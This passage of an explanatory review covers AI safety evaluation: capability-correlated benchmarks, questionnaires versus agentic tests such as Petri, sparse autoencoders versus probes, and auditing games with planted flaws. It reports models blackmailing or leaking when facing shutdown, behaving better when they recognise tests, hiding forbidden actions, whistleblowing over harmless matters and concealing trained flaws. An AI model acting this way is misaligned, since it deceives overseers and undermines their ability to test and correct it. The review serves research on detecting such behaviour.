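| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1% (3) | 0.68 (4) | 0.60 (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% (4) | 0.73 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% (5) | 0.52 (5) | 0.89 (1) |

The R-Judge ranks differ from the GPQA ranks by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For AgentHarm, the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.

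The rank correlation between AgentHarm and GPQA is zero across the five models because of Llama-3.1-8B. The other four models have the same order on both benchmarks, so without Llama the correlation would be 1. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. A correlation across twenty-six models is more stable than one across five, but a few unusual models can still change it.

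### Which tests followed capability

Ren and colleagues oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the team called correlations below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
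| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a judge model prefers | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refusing despite text optimised to break the refusal | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
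| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral problem, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the other two. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and behaviour may be general, but they warn against assuming it holds for any benchmark without measuring that benchmark's correlation with capability.

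WMDP's correlation with capability is negative because the team reversed the scale of a knowledge test. The correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's, but a developer can't improve its WMDP score just by training a bigger model.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes this with accuracy. If a model always reports confidence c and is right a share p of the time, a simplified version is

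Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p),

and lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time and says so scores 0.21, although its calibration is perfect. One that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% scores 0.0575. Across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at more than 0.95. A measure based on the first term alone correlated at only 0.20.

The finding of "around half" depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Such an experiment would measure whether people can get reliable answers from these systems. Ren and colleagues instead measured how the models' own accuracy on GPQA correlates with general capability, and a strong correlation was always likely. Their criticism is fair when someone reports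 that accuracy as progress in safety, but it doesn't show that the oversight experiments are worthless.

### What a high correlation can show

A test that tracks capability may still measure something important. If a new model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users benefit whatever the cause. But its developer can't use the score as proof that safety work succeeded. Suppose the new model scores 75% on TruthfulQA, up from 60%, and other models of the same general capability score about 74%. Greater capability alone would probably have produced nearly all of the gain.

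The correlation could also arise because the companies that can afford the strongest models do the most safety training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability among 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

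Researchers can get better evidence by comparing the same model with and without a safety method. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to BBQ, a test of bias, whose creators included one set of questions to check comprehension. Scores on that set have a 0.77 correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result.

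Besides rejecting alignment theory more broadly, Ren and colleagues recommend publishing every new safety benchmark with its correlation to general capability. They also advise researchers to move away from problems that bigger models will probably solve. This second recommendation is riskier, because a rising trend in scores doesn't show where they will level off.

### Newer models and different tests

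The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely sold language models as agents. Wang and colleagues' study is the closest later work, but it isn't a replication. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with only MMLU and GPQA. *Safetywashing* had classed GPQA as a safety benchmark.

R-Judge's correlation with general capability depends on the metric used. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general capability, while the share of harmless records that a model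 correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

One of Wang and colleagues' own findings also disappeared when they included more models. Across seven models, those that were better at clearing harmless records on R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Another early result was weaker in a larger sample. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the margin of error still included −0.44. By contrast, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after the team adjusted for MMLU and GPQA. This agreement is expected because both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but it suggests that they measure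 something other than knowledge.

These results support testing what each new benchmark tracks instead of assuming it. They can't be used to update the figure of one half, because the four benchmarks differ from those in the 2024 study.

### Asking a model what it would do

A safety test can be independent of capability and still be a poor guide to behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a short text and treat the model's answer as evidence of how it would act. In TrustLLM, for instance, a model reads that it is a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. They also criticise MACHIAVELLI, where scores did not simply rise with capability in Ren's analysis.

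An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its commands. For a questionnaire to be informative about agents, the answers a model gives without a scaffold would have to carry over to its behaviour in many scaffolds and many real situations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the gap between questionnaires and deployment with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it could secretly copy itself to avoid retirement and has to say whether it would. A deployed agent might learn of its replacement from a cheerful email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out what the email meant, and nobody would list copying itself as an option. It could also act over many steps, each harmless in isolation.

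Several kinds of evidence suggest that safety questionnaires may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. Models often change their answers when the wording changes in ways that don't affect the meaning. Tools and scaffolds can greatly change what a model can do. Most relevant to safety, models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests as agents, even without a jailbreak. In one experiment, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Preference training, like the questionnaires, mostly uses short texts.

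Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. It shows that chatbots and agents behave differently, but a questionnaire could still rank models correctly if agents were worse across the board. Studies that compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour test the prediction more directly:

- Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, had 14 models say how they usually handle everyday tasks, such as whether they state their assumptions. The answers matched the models' commonest behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.
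- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an average correlation of only 0.09 between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.
- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even when the scenarios closely matched the statements.

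*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable evidence for self-reports. They predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs when the questions were detailed and asked in the same session as the task. In separate sessions, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted a measure of honesty. Few of these comparisons concern dangerous behaviour, and some questionnaires ask for moral judgements instead of self-descriptions. Still, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who uses a questionnaire to predict what an agent will do.

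### Petri and other simulated tasks

The alternative is to give the model a task and watch what it does. AgentHarm does this with harmful tasks. In other tests from 2025, a model working as a company's agent receives information that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail an employee. Such tests are slow to build and evaluate by hand, because researchers have to invent the company, write its emails, set up the tools and then read long records of what happened.

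In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that automates most of this. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. A second model, the auditor, plans a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, reads the whole conversation and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so researchers can read the worst cases first. Anthropic says testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

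The first trial, which used 111 instructions on 14 models, found behaviour that no list of answer options would have suggested. Some models, working as agents in fictional organisations, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. That makes the scores harder to interpret, since a model may behave differently when real events don't resemble a story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric under which studies should rule out or address explanations such as pattern matching.

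Capable models also recognize when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. That figure counts only cases in which a model said it was being tested, so it misses awareness that a model didn't mention. The more realistic tests also hid some opportunities to misbehave so well that some models overlooked them, which lowers a misbehavior score without making the model safer.

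Petri saves people's time but uses a lot of computing. For the 2.0 results, two auditors each ran 181 instructions on every model, producing 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored each conversation. At the current default limit of 30 turns, those conversations could take 10,860 auditor turns per model, compared with 817 answers for TruthfulQA. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the program's documentation, warns that the auditor usually consumes the most text and that weak judges can add enough noise to hide real differences between models. It recommends comparing runs instead of looking at absolute scores.

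In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of auditor and judge matters in SimpleAudit, a similar tool of their own. They compared ordinary models with copies that had the tendency to refuse removed. The tool separated the two well, and scores varied more with the model under test than with the auditor or the judge. But the auditor and judge also mattered, and stronger auditors drew out worse behaviour. The score from a single run on an ordinary model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. The smallest judge rated 44% of the severe failures as minor or acceptable.

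Petri passed the same basic checks, which show that such a tool responds to the model it is testing. Gautam and colleagues stress that these checks don't show whether the tool's scores predict safety in actual use. Petri partly answers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection because the model has to act, but the tools it uses and the results they return are still mostly invented. An add-on called Dish goes further by using a real product's scaffold and system prompt.

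### Why the question format lasted

Questions were a reasonable choice for the systems of 2021. Language models then did little except produce text, so a text answer was close to the behaviour that mattered. ETHICS and MMLU appeared at the same conference that year, and five people worked on both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum titled a talk on his argument *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, but the streetlight comparison fits agents much better than those early models. He and Young accept that good questionnaires may still be valid for narrow risks in chat.

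Two of the five, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, later helped write *Safetywashing*, which reported how closely ETHICS scores correlate with general capability. They published this weakness in the format despite their own past work on it.

By 2024 researchers had a better way to test agents, using simulated tools in tests such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but it didn't suit every model. Wang and colleagues got usable scores for 21 of their 22 models on R-Judge, but for only 19 on AgentHarm and five on AgentDojo. A model as small as Qwen-1.5 0.5B would probably fail at simulated office work before it had a chance to misbehave. Anthropic also notes that behavioural tests usually take a long time to develop and may soon be obsolete. Petri reduced this development work, but only because models had become good enough to act as auditors.

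Anthropic then quickly adopted the cheaper alternative, Petri, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also uses it as a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. This is evidence against lock-in, although adding a new test is easier than giving up an old one. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that rival developers can trust the results.

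Elsewhere the older format, the questionnaire, has lasted longer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think questionnaires are probably still the most common tests of how models tend to behave. They report that TrustLLM has more than 500 citations, over half of them from 2025, though a paper may cite the test without running it. They suggest researchers keep using questionnaires because they are easy to set up, need little computing and produce answers that are easy to score. A researcher who had never used one would have the same reasons to start, so past investment isn't needed to explain the choice. Companies have a further incentive, since a safety score that correlates with capability will tend to improve with each new model.

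Existing software probably helped the question format at first, but that advantage is shrinking. Petri now runs on Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness, and a researcher can start an audit with a single command. Researchers still have to pay for the computing, and for a university group with a small budget, that cost is a better reason than software to stay with questionnaires.

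## Sparse autoencoders, and why interpretability teams changed course

Tools such as Petri can miss a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't mention it. Interpretability researchers try to detect such unstated awareness in the model's internal activity. In 2023 and 2024, many of them invested in sparse autoencoders, one method of reading that activity. Google DeepMind invested heavily in the method, then gave it lower priority in March 2025. In December 2026 Anthropic, which had helped popularize the method, announced that its interpretability team was now concentrating on safety work that would produce results sooner.

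### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Researchers want to know what the activations represent, but single neurons seemed to be a poor guide because many responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with its own combination of activations.

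A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network meant to separate these mixtures. It learns a long dictionary of components, called features. For each token, it computes how strongly each feature is present, sets the weak ones to zero, and adds up the rest to approximate the original activations. The dictionary may hold 131,072 features, but only a small number are active at once. Researchers hope each feature has a readable meaning, for example that one is active on text about French cities and another on insults.

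Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features,

where λ sets the price of using one more feature. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, 3.88 and 3.16. The dictionary has one feature that affects only the first number, one that affects only the second, and a mixed feature that adds 0.8 to the first for every 0.6 it adds to the second. At strength 5, the mixed feature gives 4 and 3, which is close. The two single features together give the exact numbers.

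| Features used | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed one | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| The two single ones | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Training favours the mixed feature when the sparsity penalty is higher and the other two features when it is lower. The loss does not show which description matches the concepts the model uses.

### What the scores leave out

Software can compute both parts of the loss on billions of tokens without human labels. There is no comparable formula for understanding, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. They mainly measured accuracy by how much worse the language model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the SAE's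 reconstruction. This shows how much information the SAE loses, but not whether a person can understand the features.

Researchers also tried to score how readable features are. One language model describes a feature from passages where it is active, and a model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. Averaging the accuracy of these predictions across features can mislead. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, for example, 3,584 unreadable ones could do all the reconstruction while each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. About 97% of the features would be easy to describe, but the dictionary would explain almost nothing about the model.

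Such scores also fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A random network has learned no concepts, so a good score doesn't prove that an SAE has found any.

### The investment of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied SAEs to a small one-layer model. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on their proprietary models, which outsiders could not study in the same way. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them.

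Gemma Scope, the team's largest contribution, provides SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a third. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Training them took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill some 22,500 one-terabyte drives, because storing them for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

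Google DeepMind gave the SAEs away because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set. Lieberum and colleagues contrasted this expense with older techniques such as probing. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + b.

A high score from a probe means the concept is probably present. A researcher needs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, to find the probe's weights. A probe for one layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 adjustable numbers, while an SAE with 131,072 features for the same layer has about 940 million.

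### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a comparison of the two methods. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to detect something as subtle as a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something simpler. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests because they could measure it objectively, it mattered to people outside interpretability, and it might suit SAEs.

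The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something like a word count. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals. A detector that had learned superficial signs of harm would do badly on this second set.

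Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would pick up the important concepts, while a probe with access to every activation might learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. Detectors using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples, and those using about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

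Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept that matched the labels.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE helped the team find a flaw in the data, and fixing it probably helped the linear probe too. In an early version of the dataset, the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could succeed by looking for question marks. The team noticed this because one of the best SAE features seemed to be a question-mark feature.

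Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing course, but other researchers had also found that SAEs did poorly at probing, steering models and removing knowledge from them. The team kept SAEs as one of its tools but gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

### More datasets and stronger rivals

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a broader study, had similar results. It tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, including whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, the researchers picked the best of five ordinary methods, then added SAE probes to the choices and picked again. They compared the accuracy of the two picks on new examples to measure what SAEs would add for somebody who already had the usual tools. They found no consistent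 gain, even in difficult conditions such as a shortage of training data.

Early SAE results often looked better than later ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that when they let SAE probes use a whole passage instead of its last token, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave an ordinary probe the whole passage too. "We really wanted SAEs to win", they wrote. Their experience suggests that some earlier successes may have depended on comparisons with weak baselines.

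They also found that newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features, were not significantly better at these tasks. Researchers had therefore been improving SAEs on a proxy measure, reconstruction accuracy, without much benefit to at least one of the intended uses of SAEs.

The two negative results are less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also worked on the larger study. But their team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, so they were unlikely to be biased against the method.

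### Concepts nobody has labelled

A linear probe can only be used to find a concept its user has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels, so it may reveal a concept no one expected. A commenter on the March post argued that the test missed this advantage because it started with a human definition of harm and labelled examples, and a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for that task. The SAE might have found a slightly different concept of harm that the model uses, which would match the labels less well but be a better guide to the model's behaviour.

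Google DeepMind's team largely accepts that SAEs are good for discovery. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues list cases in which SAEs helped researchers find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, plan ahead without saying so, or have a hidden goal. But they think researchers who already know what they are looking for will usually do better by collecting examples of it than by using SAEs.

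Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed another use for SAEs in the discussion of the March post. A classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies might rely partly on gender, and it is hard to train a probe for gender alone without data that separate gender from occupation. Marks and colleagues had instead looked for SAE features that seemed to concern gender and removed them. Marks later noted that deleting certain words also worked well in that case, so the result does not show that SAEs were necessary.

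It is reasonable to defend SAEs as tools for discovery, but they need testing against easier ways of forming a hypothesis, such as reading a model's written reasoning. Researchers can do this by training a model to have a secret goal and asking others to find it. This takes far more work than sorting prompts into harmful and harmless, which may be one reason the case for using SAEs this way still relies mainly on individual successes.

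### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team changed course more gradually. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did not beat simpler ways of finding the direction.

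By May 2026 Anthropic also had a new tool for discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), describes a tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy puts a set of activations into words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team confirmed these findings with independent methods.

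Reconstruction therefore remained the training signal, but text replaced the list of features. A sentence is easier to read than a list, though not necessarily more accurate. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the describing model can report thoughts that aren't there, and that researchers can't trace which part of the activations produced a given explanation.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a shift in the team's work. Its main aim had been to explain a model fully by splitting it into understandable parts and showing how they interact. Over the past year, it had put more effort into research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reported that a complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving practical. Anthropic now runs monitors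 based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Lindsey also gave reasons that had little to do with the failings of SAEs. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of it. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. The team might have moved towards this more urgent work even if SAEs had worked better. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

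### What made it possible to leave

A test of how well SAEs helped detect harmful intent gave Google DeepMind a clear reason to change course. It required fewer than 9,000 prompts, compared SAEs directly with a method that needed almost no compute, and did not depend on anyone's view of what a good feature should look like. Reconstruction scores, by contrast, could keep improving indefinitely, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

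The team could have run such a test earlier, since linear probes already existed when it trained Gemma Scope. Nanda and colleagues now regard their reliance on reconstruction and sparsity scores as a significant mistake. The streetlight effect explains the delay better than the sunk-cost fallacy does, because the training software produced these scores automatically and the team was using them before it had spent most of the money. Nanda and colleagues also admit to a bias towards intellectually exciting techniques, which would have favoured SAEs over a plain linear probe.

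Switching was also fairly easy. Probes use the same models and activations as SAEs and require much the same skills. The team could keep using its finished SAEs, so it lost little by ending work on better ones. A laboratory could also change methods without waiting for its rivals. No customer or regulator expected an SAE score, so an interpretability team mostly had to convince its colleagues, whereas an AI company that stops reporting a popular benchmark has to consider how buyers will react.

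Some of the existing infrastructure is also useful for the new methods. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse SAE features, hosts the demonstration of Gemma Scope. By October 2026 it also hosted one for an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts represented in a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). This infrastructure had initially made SAEs more attractive. Kantamneni and Engels could find flaws in their data with ordinary probes, but tools like Neuronpedia made this considerably easier.

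Alternatives to sparse autoencoders were available throughout. The earliest were simple, and the later ones gave researchers interested in discovery something else to work on. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the study of 113 datasets, later co-led the work on natural language autoencoders.

### Those who kept going, and those who returned to neurons

Google continued some work on SAEs. Later in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) later drew on it. Researchers who download these SAEs have no past spending of their own to justify, but they benefit from Google's. For a university group, a free SAE may be the best affordable way to explore a model, even if training one from scratch would not be worthwhile.

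Other researchers now doubt the original reason for building SAEs. In 2023, Anthropic's raters scored the neurons of a small model for readability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job in each direction of their activity, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has released SAEs. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how he decides whether a neuron has one job or two.

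If Cammarata is right, the field spent a great deal on untangling neurons that were less tangled than they appeared. The spending would still not have been irrational, because the models and tools of 2023 made neurons look much more tangled. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons have short descriptions and behave predictably. But neurons, like SAEs, have to compete with classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than those classifiers. Much like SAEs, they were more useful for finding hidden behaviour in a model.

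### Usefulness within two years

Judging interpretability by its near-term uses is also a choice about what to measure. Smith and colleagues could test how well harmful requests were detected because collections of such requests already existed. No similar collection exists for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this kind of comparison favours methods that beat a simple baseline on a chosen task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

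Nanda and colleagues recognise part of the danger. Their example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a test but miss a model that was careful about what it wrote. They recommend checking regularly whether a task still represents the larger goal. A task can also test understanding directly. The search for a secret goal does this, because the organisers know the answer.

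For SAEs, the practical tests were still an improvement because an SAE could fail them, as one did when a linear probe beat it at detecting harm. A lower reconstruction error could always be taken for progress. Google DeepMind's team also aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and this time limit is harder to defend. Critics argue that Newton could not have named the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, but disagree among themselves about how much priority it deserves.

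## The dispute over measurable progress in alignment research

Google DeepMind's team could compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes because it had prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Most alignment research has no such labels. Its goal is for AI systems to behave as their developers intend, even in situations nobody has tested. Some researchers want to build better measures, while others think the desire for measurable results has already drawn the field towards easy problems.

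This dispute is about the streetlight effect, which can have several causes. Researchers may choose a problem because the tools for it already exist, because they can make progress on it, or because funders and journals reward the results. Only the first cause involves past investment in measurement.

### Why safety is hard to test

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, compares AI safety with car safety in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. A company can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real crash. A fault that still gets through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a developer may learn much less from testing an AI system.

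A system that behaves well in tests may only have learned to hide its misbehavior. It may also behave well only while people can still shut it down, and nobody can safely test what it would do once people can't. Today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so findings about them may not apply to those later systems. Systems far more capable than people could also cause problems nobody has experienced before.

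The comparison with mice has become weaker since Karnofsky made it, because models now recognise tests and have tried to hide forbidden actions. Researchers can study this behaviour directly, but it makes test results harder to trust. Suppose a developer finds 40 deceptive answers in 1,000 test conversations, changes the training, and then finds only five. The model may have become more honest, or better at recognising tests. Running 100,000 conversations would give a more precise rate but wouldn't show which of these happened.

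### How a field could drift without any infrastructure

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of his colleagues work on problems because those problems are easy. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she has made no headway, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges. He produces small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether those results make anyone safer.

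This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 researchers start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 80% of those working on easy problems and 30% of those working on hard ones get results, and the rest leave. After three years, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and one on a hard problem, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

Past spending on tools or data doesn't cause this. The same thing could happen in a field that needed almost no equipment or data, as long as funders could see results more easily than they could judge their value. It also doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, since Alice may be right to stop.

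Wentworth thinks companies choose among theories in a similar way. The head of an AI company who wants to win the race to powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory is most compatible with racing.

Wentworth adds a second mechanism, because he doubts that selection explains everything. Another newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how to solve the problem without reliable feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version. Funders have not rejected her, so paying her for longer might not help. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can find ways to start on the hard problems, and to let them form a mostly separate community.

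### Replies to Wentworth

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things and links to other essays that argue for this. He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. His model therefore explains how a field could drift toward easy problems, but it is not evidence that alignment research has done so.

The history of AI gives some reason for doubt. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning. Making those networks larger led to today's models, while direct work on meaning achieved much less. Most AI papers contributed nothing to this progress, so a field can waste a lot of effort and still advance quickly. That is reassuring only if funders keep supporting the few people who do useful work, and Wentworth doubts they will.

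Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard and important. A researcher could work on the wrong one for ten years, and the lack of results would not reveal the mistake, because people working on the right one might have none either. Bob at least finds out when an experiment fails. A supporter of Wentworth could answer that small steps may eventually reach the hard problems, but not before somebody builds a dangerous system. The strength of that answer depends on how much time is left, which neither side can measure.

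### Marks's proposal

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (August 2025), by Sam Marks of Anthropic, starts from a similar diagnosis but reaches a very different conclusion. People who design network architectures can test whether a new design predicts text better when a given amount of computing is used as efficiently as possible. Alignment researchers have no comparable test. Marks thinks this leaves newcomers unsure what to work on, lets a few senior people decide what is important, and gives researchers little feedback on a project beyond how well others receive the finished paper. Without such a test, funders would probably reward visible output, as Wentworth says, and Marks wants to give them a better measure of progress.

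His proposed measure is how often an automated auditor finds a flaw that researchers have deliberately planted in a test model. It is based on an auditing game that Anthropic first played with people:

1. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw and to conceal it.
2. The auditors receive the model and some tools, but nobody tells them what the flaw is.
3. They question the model, examine its activations or search its training data, and then submit their conclusions.
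4. The organisers compare these conclusions with the flaw they planted.

In the first game, the model had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. Three of the four human teams found the hidden aim.

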